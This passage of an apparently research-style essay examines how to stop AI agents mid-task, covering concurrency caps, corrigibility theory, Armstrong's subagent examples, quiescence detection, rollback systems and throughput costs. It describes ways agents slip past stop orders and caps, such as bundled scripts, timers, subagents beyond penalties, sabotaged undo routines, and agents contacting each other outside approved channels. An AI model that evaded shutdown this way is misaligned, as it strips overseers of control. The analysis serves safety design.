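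A stricter harness could block the agent from contacting anyone who doesn't confirm completion. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so is also a possible route out of the operator's control. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this tension the leakage problem.

### Who decides what counts as one operation

Operations that stay inside the tree can also be undercounted if the agent bundles them together. The database agent might write a script that copies twenty blocks at the same time. A cap of one task or one command would allow this, because the script is one task on the agent's list and the harness receives it as one command. A cap of one process might allow it too, since a single program can have twenty requests open to a database server.

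A time limit solves half of the problem. If the script has to finish within ten minutes, and the system stops admitting new operations, nothing will be in progress within ten minutes. But a sudden halt could still leave twenty blocks split, while a cap of one is meant to leave at most one. And if the time limit applies to copy jobs but not to bundles of them, the agent can make the whole migration a single task that won't finish for about twenty hours.

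A cap on operations in progress may not count work scheduled for later. For example, a job might run for one minute at the start of every hour and set a timer for the next run before it exits. For the other 59 minutes, the agent would look idle to a manager. If the manager stopped the agent but left the timer alone, the work would start again on the hour. Cancelling the timer could leave promised work undone, such as a website switch that the agent has told customers will happen at 11:00.

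A cap requires someone to decide what counts as one operation, and neither the agent nor the harness does this well. If the agent decides, it can put any amount of work into one task, so the cap doesn't restrict it. If the harness decides, it has to rely on things that software can recognize, such as calls and processes, so it misses other obligations, such as the 11:00 switch and the confirmation due from the billing firm.

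The people who build the tools could instead decide what counts as an operation in progress. A tool for scheduling website switches could open an entry when the agent uses it, and close the entry once the switch has happened or someone has safely withdrawn it. The agent would have no say in the definition, and the harness wouldn't have to interpret the work. This largely resolves the dilemma for an agent with a few narrow tools. It doesn't work for general-purpose tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, because what they set in motion depends on what the agent types.

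For those, a second model could read each request and estimate what obligations it will leave unfinished. *Safe AI Evaluation* proposes using several supervisors to judge the consequences of proposed actions, but warns that they may all rely on the same wrong information, so their agreement doesn't show that an action is safe. It also proposes an independent verifier, because checking a specific safety condition can be easier than doing the task. For example, a verifier can check whether a copy job is still running without knowing how to copy a database. The article adds that not every safety property is easier to check in this way. Unfinished obligations seem mostly not to be, because the verifier would need to understand a migration about as well as the agent does to tell whether it has left anything owing to customers or the billing firm.

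### Why evasion needs no intent

An agent can do all of this without wanting to avoid a stop order. Suppose its developers train it to finish migrations quickly, in a harness with a cap of one. Some attempts use a script that copies two blocks at once, which cuts the time for all 200 from more than 33 hours to less than 17. Training makes whatever led to the faster attempts more common, even if the agent doesn't know there is a cap. Handing work to an uncounted service, or leaving it in a queue, can save time in the same way. Training for speed in effect selects for work that the harness doesn't count, because the cap doesn't slow that work down.

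Competition between developers pushes in the same direction. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends rewarding agents for meeting safety objectives as well as for completing tasks quickly. It warns that if safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, agents that have them could lose business to agents that don't. It suggests a safety certificate that would let an agent charge more, but acknowledges that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

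As with overlapping jobs, the agent's motive may not be clear from its records, since engineers also write batch scripts, schedule jobs for the night and pass work to outside firms. A rule against deliberate evasion would therefore be hard to enforce and would miss most of the problem. The harness has to count the work whatever the agent's reason for it.

### What corrigibility theory asks of subagents

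Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ran into a similar problem when they tried to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. One requirement was that the agent have reason to build subagents and successors only if these also obey shutdown commands. They found that a method called utility indifference fails this requirement, even though the agent has no incentive to avoid shutting down.

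Utility indifference is meant to make the agent not care whether anyone presses the button. Call the agent's ordinary score U_N, and let U_S be a score that rewards it for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction f, which depends on what the agent did beforehand:

f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

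The correction makes the two cases worth the same on average, so the agent will not give up any of its ordinary score to change the chance of a press.

Now the agent begins a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button takes a little extra effort. Suppose the project is worth 100 without that effort and 99 with it, and the shutdown score is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep going.

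| Software the agent writes | Ordinary score, nobody presses | Shutdown score, somebody presses | Correction f | Total, somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines keep going | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent chooses machines that keep going because the correction cancels the penalty, so it gets 100 instead of 99 whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the penalty.

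Similarly, an agent trained for speed under a cap with loopholes has no reason to take the time to keep its delegated work stoppable if nothing rewards it for doing so.

Soares and colleagues leave open how much time the agent should spend making sure it can shut down. They note that "at all costs" would be the wrong answer, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also find it hard to say what shutting down means once a building is half-finished. Halting the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything could keep parts of the agent running for days. The manager who said "when it is safe" also didn't define what shutting down would involve.

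Their argument is also an objection to caps in general. They say that adding penalties to an agent with bad incentives encourages it to search for exotic behavior that the penalty's definitions don't cover, and they expect good designs to remove the incentive instead of blocking particular routes. The objection is serious if the agent is more capable than the people who wrote the definitions. It is weaker for an agent that copies customer records and gets around the cap as a by-product of working fast, since engineers can find and close many of those routes.

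*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* tries to meet the requirement about subagents by changing how the agent makes decisions. The agent has two parts. One pursues the ordinary goal and plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, while the other pursues shutdown and plans as if somebody certainly will. Either part can veto an action, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. If the agent considers creating a child agent that would ignore the button, the shutdown part vetoes the plan because it expects a worse result than the default. It would also veto creating a child that would itself create such agents, so the requirement should hold for every generation.

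The shutdown part's veto depends on what its utility function counts as a proper shutdown. The proposal assumes a suitable function, though by its own account nobody knows how to construct one. If the function doesn't treat the 11:00 timer as unfinished work, the shutdown part has no reason to veto the timer. The proposal also leaves open how to ensure that both parts and the human operators mean the same thing by "button pressed".

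### Armstrong's robots

Stuart Armstrong argues in *The subagent problem is really hard* that once an AI has created subagents to carry out its task, switching off the original achieves little. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) writes that an imperfect definition of a subagent lets the AI build one that falls just outside it. He considers defining subagents by how much information they process, but thinks this will probably fail too.

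*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) gives his most detailed example. A robot on a grid earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. To discourage it from gaining too much power, the designers penalize it if it becomes better able to reach a red button than if it had done nothing. The short route to the blue button runs close to the red one, so on its own the robot would take a long detour. Instead, it builds a second robot and sends that one by the short route. The first robot avoids the penalty because it has stayed where it was, and the formula measures only how easily it could get the red button pressed.

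A cap that counts each agent's operations separately has the same flaw, but the example also shows a less obvious one. If the first robot could still give orders, it could tell the second to step onto the red button, and the penalty would return. The first robot avoids the penalty only by giving up some control over the second. A harness that counted only the operations an agent could still cancel would create a similar incentive. The agent could lower its count by giving up the ability to cancel an operation, which would also make that operation harder to stop.

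The second robot doesn't have to make any decisions. Armstrong notes that it could be a boulder rolling past the red button, and asks what it would mean to suppose the boulder had decided to go elsewhere. Timers and queued messages don't make decisions either, so a rule that checks for subagents will miss them.

One version of the penalty worked. If the robot is penalized for losing power instead of gaining it, relative to a world in which it never acted, it can build a helper only if doing so doesn't weaken it. This suggests adding a rule to the cap that the agent may start only operations the harness can cancel. The rule would remove the advantage of handing work to something outside the harness's control, but it would also forbid most emails, since they can't be cancelled once sent.

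### Permissions that expire

A tree-wide count requires the harness to track every part of the tree. Expiring permissions avoid this. Every agent, subagent and script would need a valid permission to start an operation, and each permission would lapse after, say, five minutes unless the harness renewed it. When a stop order arrives, the harness stops renewing, and within five minutes no permission is valid. The harness needs no record of who holds permissions or how many copies exist. An operation that starts just before the last permission lapses still finishes within its own time limit, D. If permissions last for L, the drain time is at most L + D, or fifteen minutes for the ten-minute copy jobs.

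The bound holds only if the systems that do the work check permissions every time. Reid and colleagues recommend this for privileged actions, especially after handoffs, delays and retries, and stress that an agent must not be able to delegate more authority than it currently has. A machine whose clock runs slow will keep accepting a permission after it expires, so any difference between clocks adds to L. A parent that is partway through still needs permission to start its children, so the harness must keep renewing some permissions during the drain and track which ones.

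Once another system has accepted the work, as in Zhu and Wang's example of the queued message, the permission no longer matters unless that system checks it again before acting. The technician who received the email needs no permission from the harness.

The hardest case is a task, described in *Safe AI Evaluation*, that starts when the agent stops sending a regular signal. If the task needs a valid permission to start, letting that permission lapse prevents it from starting. But if the task runs on a machine that doesn't check permissions, and the agent needs permission to send the signal, letting the agent's permission lapse starts the task.

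### How to tell that delegated work has finished

*Distributional AGI Safety* calls for tracking delegated work and for procedures to resume it safely if the interruption turns out to have been a mistake. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to a legal owner, including agents that other agents help create. These records would let the manager find every part of the tree of delegated work, but the work may not be over even if every part is idle.

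Suppose a monitoring program checks whether two subagents are idle. At 10:20 it finds the first idle. At 10:21 the second sends the first a copying job and then has nothing left to do. At 10:22 the program finds the second idle too. Both results were correct when the program checked, but the first subagent is about to start copying. Checking both at the same instant wouldn't help if the message assigning the job was still on its way.

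Computer scientists call this problem quiescence detection. *An Example of Stepwise Refinement of Distributed Programs* (Chandy and Misra, 1986) defines a system as quiescent when every process has stopped and no message in transit can restart one. Neither the sender nor the receiver can look inside the channel between them, so they have to cooperate. In one method, the sender puts a marker into the channel. Messages arrive in the order they were sent, so when the marker arrives, everything sent before it has arrived too. If the sender has sent no new work since the marker, the channel is clear. In the other method, the receiver acknowledges every message that could restart work.

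Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solve a version of the problem that closely resembles delegation. One machine starts the work, and any machine that receives a message may pass parts of the work on by sending messages to others. Each message must be answered with one signal. Each machine keeps track of the messages it hasn't yet answered and counts the messages it has sent that haven't been answered. It must answer the message that first brought it into the work last, and only after all the messages it sent have been answered.

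In the database example, the main agent asks a subagent to move one region, and the subagent starts a copy job on another machine. Even if the subagent has nothing more to do, it can't answer the main agent until the copy job has answered it. When the copying ends, the copy job answers the subagent, the subagent answers the main agent, and the main agent's count of unanswered messages falls to zero.

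Dijkstra and Scholten prove that this zero appears only after all the work has ended, and within a bounded number of steps. It can't appear early because every machine still involved has an unanswered message from the machine that first brought it in. These messages form a chain back to the first machine, so if all the messages that machine sent have been answered, no other machine is still involved. No machine needs a map of the others, and the method works even if machines delegate to one another in circles.

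The main agent's count of unanswered messages can't serve as a cap, since one message may have a single copy job behind it or a thousand. The method also doesn't bring the work to an end. Its proof assumes that each machine sends a finite number of messages, which is not true of an agent that keeps starting overlapping jobs forever. A harness would have to stop admitting new jobs first, then use the signals to detect when the remaining ones had finished.

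Both papers also assume that an idle machine stays idle until a message wakes it. A timer violates this assumption, so a subagent that has set one for 11:00 must count as busy until the timer fires or is cancelled. The harness therefore still has to detect pending commitments that have no running process.

The signals are only as reliable as the participants. If one gets lost, the main agent's count stays above zero and the manager waits longer than necessary. A signal that comes too soon is worse, because the count can reach zero while work is still under way. This can happen if the billing firm's server answers when it receives a request instead of when it has carried it out. Chandy and Misra's algorithm also assumes a fixed set of processes and channels, whereas agents can create new ones while they work. In July 2026, Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate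 during a test that was supposed to keep them apart, and organized their own message board. A detector that monitored only the approved channels would have missed any work those messages set off.

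## Evidence from computer systems that must be interrupted while busy

Engineers needed to interrupt busy computers long before AI agents existed. A database must make programs wait to read a record so that another program can change it. An operator may need to replace part of a program without stopping it, and a processor must be able to pause one program midway and resume it later. The classic solutions control when new work may start or when finished work takes effect. Limits on how much can run at once play a minor part, if any.

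### Readers and writers

*Concurrent Control with "Readers" and "Writers"* (Courtois, Heymans and Parnas, 1971) is about sharing a resource, such as a file, that some programs only read and others change. Any number of readers can use the file together, but a writer must have it to itself. A waiting writer therefore needs a moment when no reader is active, just as a manager who wants to stop an agent between operations needs a moment when none is in progress.

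The paper gives two short programs. In the first, each arriving reader adds one to a count and each departing reader subtracts one. The reader that raises the count from zero locks the file against writers, and the reader that returns it to zero unlocks it. Other readers don't change the lock, so the file stays locked for as long as readers overlap. Courtois and colleagues point out that a writer could wait indefinitely. They accepted this because the first program was meant to ensure that no reader waits merely because a writer is waiting.

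The second program adds a lock at the entrance so that a writer can start as soon as possible. A writer that is ready takes this lock, and any reader that arrives afterwards has to wait, even while the writer is still waiting. When the readers already inside have finished and the count reaches zero, the writer goes in. Neither program limits the number of readers.

Limiting the number of readers wouldn't have helped the writer. If two could read at once, they could still overlap like the copy jobs and keep the file in use. If only one could, the file would be free for an instant after each reader, but the next reader and the writer might both be waiting for it. Courtois and colleagues make no assumption about which waiting program goes next, so it could be a reader every time.

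The second program has an extra lock because, without it, several readers and a writer could be waiting at the entrance together, and a reader might get in first. The lock lets only one reader at a time approach the entrance, so when that reader has passed, the writer is the only one waiting. An agent's harness needs something similar. If a stop order joins the same queue as the agent's requests, behind a hundred of them, the harness could start all hundred before it reads the order.

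If writers have priority, a steady stream of them can keep readers out forever. Similarly, anyone who can block an agent from starting new operations can keep it from ever working again, by issuing repeated stop orders or scheduling backups too close together. A safety control should probably give stopping priority over work, but the operator should then restrict who can use it.

The paper contains no measurements, and its programs work only if every reader and writer cooperates. Each reader runs the entrance code itself, so a reader whose programmer left those lines out would enter without waiting. An agent that acts against the limit is like that reader. Holding back newcomers still works against such an agent, but only if the harness runs the entrance code and the agent has no other way in. The code also has to be correct, which is harder than its length suggests. The second program is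 only a couple of dozen lines long, yet Courtois et al. thank a colleague for finding an error in an earlier version.

### Replacing part of a running program

*The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990), by Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee, addresses the related problem of replacing one component of a distributed program while the rest keeps running. In their model, components start transactions with one another, which are exchanges of messages that finish within a bounded time. Replacing a component mid-transaction could leave its partner waiting for an answer that never comes, or with an incomplete result.

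"The Evolving Philosophers Problem: Dynamic Change Management" defines two states for a component. A component is passive if it has no unfinished transaction of its own and will not start any, although it still answers transactions that others start. It is quiescent if it is also not serving anyone else's transaction, and no other component has started or will start a transaction that needs it. An operator can safely replace a quiescent component. The paper uses "quiescent" for a single component, whereas a quiescent moment for an agent covers everything the agent has started.

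A passive component has to keep serving requests because other components may need it to finish their transactions. Suppose the manager wants to replace the program that tests copied blocks while several movers are running. Each mover copies a block, has the tester check it and then sends the notices. If the tester refused all requests from the moment of the order, the movers still copying would never finish. Their unfinished transactions would still depend on the tester, so it would never become quiescent.

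Kramer and Magee instead make the movers passive. The movers finish the blocks they have begun and start no others, and the tester keeps responding to their requests until the last block is done, after which no more requests can arrive. If one component's transactions can trigger others further along, every component that could indirectly cause a request to the tester must also become passive. The same reasoning underlies the rule that a draining harness should refuse new parent operations but accept the children of running ones.

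Under quiescence, replacing one small component can idle a large part of the system. Yves Vandewoude, Peter Ebraert and colleagues (2007) proposed a weaker condition in *Tranquility*. As with quiescence, the component must have no unfinished transaction of its own and must not start any. It must also not be processing a request. But its neighbors may be partway through transactions that involve it, unless one of those transactions has already used it and might use it again.

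Suppose a mover spends ten minutes copying, four minutes waiting for the test and two minutes sending notices. To make the tester quiescent, the operator might have to wait sixteen minutes for a mover that had just begun. Under the weaker condition, the longest wait for a single mover would be the four minutes of the test. The operator could replace the tester at once while the mover was copying, because it had not used the tester yet, or sending notices, because it would not use it again. Vandewoude and colleagues implemented the weaker condition on a platform for component-based software and, using data from a case study, found it less disruptive than quiescence.

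But the component may never reach this state. If a new mover starts every three minutes, a new four-minute test also starts every three minutes, so the tester is always busy, and the condition does not stop new movers from starting. Vandewoude and colleagues acknowledge that a component used in an endless series of overlapping transactions may never become tranquil, and they suggest falling back on quiescence in that case. Making the movers passive brings the tester to rest, provided that their transactions end.

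The weaker condition is also easier for an uncooperative agent to exploit, because it depends on whether a neighbor might still need the component, and often only the neighbor knows that. An agent that wanted to keep a tool or subagent running could always say it might need it again. Quiescence is harder to exploit, because a harness can refuse new transactions and wait for the old ones to finish without asking what any agent plans to do. But an agent could still start new work by labeling it as a child of something already under way.

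### How processors stop as if they had worked in order

A pipelined processor has several instructions in progress at once, but programmers write as though each instruction finishes before the next begins. An interrupt makes the processor stop the program and save its place, since it may later have to resume from exactly there. Smith and Pleszkun (1988), in *Implementing Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors*, call an interrupt precise if every instruction before the saved place has taken full effect and no instruction after it has had any effect. An instruction that caused the interrupt must have either finished or not started.

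In one example, a program adds two lists of numbers. One instruction adds a pair of decimal numbers, which takes six clock ticks, and the next adds one to a counter, which takes two, so the counter changes before the decimal addition finishes. If that addition then overflows, the program's state doesn't match any point in the order its instructions were written.

The simplest fix is to make instructions finish in order, so that a quick one waits for the slow one ahead of it. A faster method is a reorder buffer, a short list with one entry for each instruction in progress, in the order they started. An instruction can finish at any time, but its result goes into the list first. The processor copies the oldest entry's result into its registers, which hold the program's working values, only when that entry is complete and free of errors, then moves on to the next entry. If the oldest entry contains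 an error, the processor discards everything behind it.

Changes to main memory need more care because the buffer doesn't hold them. The processor either waits to start an instruction that changes memory until the earlier ones are done, or starts it but holds back the change until all earlier instructions are known to be free of errors.

With a plain reorder buffer, an instruction that needs an earlier result must wait until that result reaches the registers. Extra wiring, called bypasses, lets the instruction read the result straight from the buffer. Smith and Pleszkun simulated these methods on 14 standard numerical loops for a Cray-1S, a supercomputer whose interrupts were not always precise. The table gives the extra running time compared with the ordinary machine.

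| Method | Memory changes wait to start until the pipeline is empty | Memory changes start, then wait for permission |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in order | 23% | 16% |
| Reorder buffer, 3 entries | 33% | 31% |
| Reorder buffer, 8 entries | 18% | 12% |
| Buffer with bypasses, 3 entries | 31% | 28% |
| Buffer with bypasses, 4 entries | 17% | 12% |
| Buffer with bypasses, 8 entries | 12% | 3% |

Precise interrupts reduce speed by only about 3% with eight entries and bypasses. The figures don't include any slowdown from the additional circuitry, which could make each clock tick longer.

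The buffer's length is in effect a concurrency cap, because the processor can't start another instruction when every entry is full. Interrupts are precise because the processor keeps results provisional until everything before them is settled, not because of the cap. Buffers with three and eight entries both give a precise state, but the three-entry buffer is slower than finishing instructions in order.

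The database agent could work the same way. It could copy many blocks at once into a staging area that no customer uses, and put each block into service only after all the earlier ones had passed their tests. If someone stopped it suddenly, blocks 1 to 57 might be live on the new server, and every later block would still be live on the old one. The half-finished copies could be thrown away. The agent would keep most of the speed gained by copying blocks at the same time, and the migration would be left in a state it could have reached by moving one block at a time.

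A processor can handle a stop order from outside more easily than an internal error. Smith and Pleszkun note that the hardware can check for outside interrupts, such as those from a timer, before it starts an instruction. If it finds one, it starts no more instructions and waits for those in progress to finish. This drain is tolerable because the slowest instruction in their example takes eleven clock ticks. The reorder buffer is for errors that come to light after later instructions have already run.

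Enforcement carries over least well. An instruction can write to a register only through circuits that the designers control, but an agent with a command line might bypass the staging area and write straight to the live database unless its credentials restrict it to staging. With that restriction, the harness or a separate program with its own credentials would have to put the blocks into service.

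### Abortable plans and sagas

Smith and Pleszkun also describe a method that lets instructions change the registers immediately. Before each change, the processor saves the old value in a history buffer. If an error occurs, the processor starts no new instructions, lets the running ones finish and then restores the old values, beginning with the most recently saved.

*Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016) applies a similar idea to an advanced AI. Suppose an AI told to paint a car pink starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. A shutdown button would make the AI suspend itself, but the machines might carry on. An AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that a single instruction, given at any time, would make them and all their copies quietly destroy themselves. A plan is abortable if carrying out part of it and then aborting would have very little total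 effect on the world.

Long transactions can hold on to parts of a database and keep shorter ones waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that was carried out.

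Compensation is weaker than restoring an old register value. Each short transaction takes effect when it finishes, so other people can see and use the result before the saga is over. If a block of customers has gone live on the new server, some may have placed orders there. Restoring the old block would lose those orders, so the compensating transaction must also copy them to the old server.

If every operation can be aborted, the manager no longer needs to wait for a quiescent moment, so the cap limits only the time needed for clean-up. The harness admits no new operations and undoes those in progress. With a cap of K, this takes at most U, the time limit for undoing one operation, if the harness can undo them all at the same time, or K × U if it must undo them one by one. If the limit is three minutes per copy job, undoing them one by one takes at most six minutes with a cap of two and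 an hour with a cap of twenty.

Finishing a job is sometimes quicker than undoing it. At 10:08 the older copy job needs two more minutes to finish and would take three to roll back. The newer one needs eight more minutes to finish and would also take three to roll back. Counting only the copy jobs, a harness that let the older one finish and rolled back the newer one would be done at 10:11, compared with 10:16 if it let both finish.

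A cap on operations in flight doesn't limit the clean-up if an abort also undoes finished steps. If the agent treats the whole migration as one saga, a stop order after 150 blocks could require compensating for all 150, even though only one job was running. At three minutes each, that would take seven and a half hours. For abortable work, it therefore makes more sense to limit the number of steps the harness might still have to undo. Treating each block as its own saga would keep that number small.

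### Rollback for language-model agents

Developers have recently begun to build transactions into agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agentic transaction as a bounded series of steps toward a task. The transaction takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for its effects.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. The system allows an action only if there is a matching action to undo it. It replaces some destructive commands with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Before a repair, the agent records the state of the service, and during the repair it keeps a stack of its actions. Afterwards it checks whether a severity score, based on alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity, has risen.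 If it has, an undo agent reverses the actions in the stack, starting with the most recent.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a repair shuts down a service, installs a faulty update and restarts it, raising the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30. The system undoes the repair and the severity returns to 15. They prove that the severity is never higher at the end of a transaction than at the start. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is difficult in practice when a service has its own internal state or deals with outside systems. The proof also covers only the state between transactions, not the period during the repair when users cannot reach the service.

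STRATUS has two limits that resemble a cap on operations in progress. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and a transaction may contain at most twenty commands. Abortable work needs the second kind of limit because it restricts how many steps an abort may have to reverse. On two sets of test problems, Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. They credit much of this improvement to the agent's ability to undo a failed repair and try another.

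*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that when several agents change the same data, aborting one must not undo what another did. A single agent with overlapping jobs would have the same problem, which the one-at-a-time rule avoids. The paper adds that a single agent may edit local files, write to a database and call a web service, and that nobody has yet worked out how to coordinate rollback across such a mixture. It proposes attaching one identifier to everything a task touches, so that the harness can find it all later.

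Another approach, used by the Cordon system (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), is to apply an agent's file changes to a separate copy that only the agent sees and keep its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is done, the system checks all the changes and messages together, then either puts them into effect or discards them. This resembles a reorder buffer, with the outbox corresponding to the held-back memory changes.

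Cordon's developers tested rollback in 15 trials covering five scripted failures. The rollback itself took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly afterwards in every trial. The restore command in Git, a common tool for tracking file versions, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials but failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

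The rollback is so fast because Cordon copies the working directory before running a command. Copying takes longer as the directory grows. That is reasonable for a folder of code, but copying a customer database could take as long as the migration. If Cordon's own process crashes while a command is running, it can't always determine how far the command got, and it leaves the case for a person to review.

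A sudden halt can easily cut an agent off after it has sent a request but before the answer arrives, leaving it unclear whether the change happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this uncertainty by running each task twice under the same conditions, except that in one run the remote server made the change but its confirmation was lost. Agents completed 84% of the tasks in the normal run. Of those tasks, they completed only 47% correctly when the confirmation was lost. Agents that simply tried again repeated the change in 53% of trials, for instance by charging a customer twice.

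The main study used two small open models, with three and eight billion parameters, so its percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. But Sah and colleagues saw the same gap with commercial models, and part of the cause lies outside the model. A method that logged the agent's own requests but could not query the server about what had happened succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 43% for simply trying again. Attaching a unique label to each request, so that the server can detect a repeat, gave 100% success and no duplicates on the three services that supported such labels. Whoever cleans up after an agent also needs the systems it was using to report what happened or detect repeated requests.

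### Who should write and run the undo

How well an abort works depends on the instructions for undoing the agent's actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), an earlier system called SagaLLM has a language model draft the compensating actions when it lays out the workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues against relying on the model to work out how to recover from a failure, because this is expensive and the model may make things up. RAC logs the agent's actions, and software outside the model uses the log to undo them, starting with the latest.

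The need to stop an agent is a further reason not to let the model write the undo instructions. An agent that preferred not to lose its work could supply an undo that did nothing, took hours, or started new work when the order to abort arrived. An agent trained for speed might also write the instructions carelessly, since they almost never run. The people who build the tools are better placed to write them, and the harness can test them in advance by aborting some harmless operations at random.

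The harness also has to keep the undo process running after stopping the agent. If that process uses the agent's password and the stop order has just cancelled that password, the undo will fail halfway. The undo process should have its own credentials, which allow it to reverse changes but not to make new ones.

### Messages that nobody can take back

Rollback is hardest when an action cannot be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of handling such actions. Its system carries out reversible actions immediately and undoes them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and bank transfers, until the task has succeeded. When it holds an email, it sends the agent a notice that the email is queued.

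They ran 500 trials in which a task failed and its email should never have gone out.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact, as in a saga | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, emails held until the task succeeds | 0 |
| Atomix, emails wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

Two other methods that held back the emails also let none through, so the result comes from holding emails back rather than from anything specific to Atomix. In another 500 trials where the email should have gone out, every method sent it. Compensation did badly because sending an apology doesn't remove the first email from anyone's inbox. If the first email gave customers new payment details, some may have paid before the correction arrived.

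The last row matters most for an agent that acts against the limit. Atomix relies on each tool's adapter, the software that connects the tool, to label actions correctly, and a wrong label let through 60% of the unwanted emails. Atomix also controls only actions that pass through an adapter. An agent that can log in to a mail service through a web browser may be able to send an email that reaches Atomix only as a few mouse clicks.

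Atomix seals a transaction against new actions once every call in it has returned or been cancelled. If the agent then tries to add one, the system aborts the whole transaction. An agent that kept adding work to stay busy would therefore lose the work it had already done.

Rollback did not make agents reliable in general. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail, agents using Atomix completed 57% of customer-service tasks cleanly. Most of the other methods had rates between 0% and 7%, but returning to a checkpoint reached 53%. With 30 tasks per method, the difference between 53% and 57% is not meaningful.

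Holding messages until a task ends works for final notices, but not when the agent needs a reply to continue. If the database agent has to ask the billing firm which account format to use, the harness must release the question before the copying can start. The person who answers may then start acting on what the agent wrote. If the agent told the firm to expect 200 blocks by tomorrow, a rollback on the company's own servers would not undo anything the firm had done to prepare.

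Releasing the held messages also takes time. Suppose a block is ready in the staging area and its notices are in the outbox. Until the harness puts the block into service and starts sending, it can discard both, and no customer will know. Once the first notice has gone, the harness can stop cleanly only by sending the rest. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that if a failure occurs partway through a series of irreversible actions, software at this level can only retry, stop and record what went out. Sending a single message for the whole batch would shorten the period when the harness can't stop cleanly, but would not remove the problem for work that involves several outside systems.

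A cap is still useful for this final stage. The harness could let the agent copy and test several blocks at once, up to the number whose loss would be acceptable, but release only one block at a time. If putting a block into service and sending its notices takes two minutes, and discarding unfinished copies takes three, the manager would wait at most three minutes, provided that the harness can do both at once. This applies the ordinary drain bound only to the step that nobody can undo. Because the harness won't interrupt that step, an agent would have a reason to hide work in it, so the harness would have to fix the contents of each release before it begins and put a time limit on it.

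## What a cap costs in speed

A cap on all the database agent's operations can slow it throughout, while releasing one block at a time slows it only at the last stage of each move. How much the cap slows the agent depends on how long operations take and how many have to wait for others.

### How many slots an agent needs

Suppose an agent's operations take 60 seconds each and it can start one every five seconds. Without a cap, it would have twelve in progress at once. With a cap of six, it can start one only every ten seconds on average, which halves its throughput. A cap of one cuts throughput to a twelfth.

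The average number of operations in flight equals the throughput multiplied by the average duration. This is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961. A cap keeps the number in flight at or below K, so throughput can't exceed K divided by the average duration. This is because a cap of K provides K slots, or K hours of slot time per hour, and each operation occupies one slot for as long as it runs.

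A cap of twelve or more does not slow this agent if it starts operations at regular intervals. If it starts them at random times at the same average rate, it would average twelve in progress without a cap. Under the Poisson model, it would have more than twelve in progress about 42% of the time, and more than twenty about 1% of the time. A cap that rarely slows the agent therefore has to be well above the average.

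The database agent needs fewer slots. It has about 1.7 copy jobs in flight on average and never more than two, so a cap of two doesn't slow it down. A cap of one would add about 13 hours to the migration.

These figures assume that an operation takes the same time however many others are running, but operations that share a server often slow each other down. If two copy jobs each ran at half speed when run together, a cap of one would not slow the work, because the server would finish the same number of blocks per hour either way. Running too many operations at once can even halt the work. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine. They had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

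### When operations have to wait for each other

Extra slots don't help when each operation needs the result of the one before. Suppose a job consists of 40 one-minute operations, and the longest chain that must run one after another has eight. The job takes 40 minutes with one slot, and at least eight minutes however many slots it has.

Let W be the total work, C the length of the longest chain and T the time the job takes. T is at least W/K, because K slots can't do more than K minutes of work per minute, and it is at least C. In the 1960s the mathematician Ronald Graham proved an upper limit as well:

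T ≤ W/K + (1 − 1/K) × C.

Graham's bound requires the harness to fill a free slot whenever an operation is ready to run, so a slot is empty only when every ready operation is already running. Working backwards from the last operation to finish, we can find a chain that has an operation running whenever a slot is empty. The periods with an empty slot therefore add up to at most C, and at most K − 1 slots are empty during them, so the total empty slot time is at most (K − 1) × C. The K slots provide K × T minutes in total, made up of W minutes of work and the empty time. Dividing by K shows that T is at most W/K + (K − 1) × C/K.

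| Slots (K) | Job takes at least | Job takes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min | 40 min |
| 2 | 20 min | 24 min |
| 3 | 13.3 min | 18.7 min |
| 6 | 8 min | 13.3 min |
| 12 | 8 min | 10.7 min |
| Unlimited | 8 min | 8 min |

Raising the cap from one to two saves at least 16 minutes, while removing a cap of six saves at most 5.3 minutes. Low caps therefore slow the agent down by far the most, which is awkward because only a cap of one creates a boundary between operations by itself.

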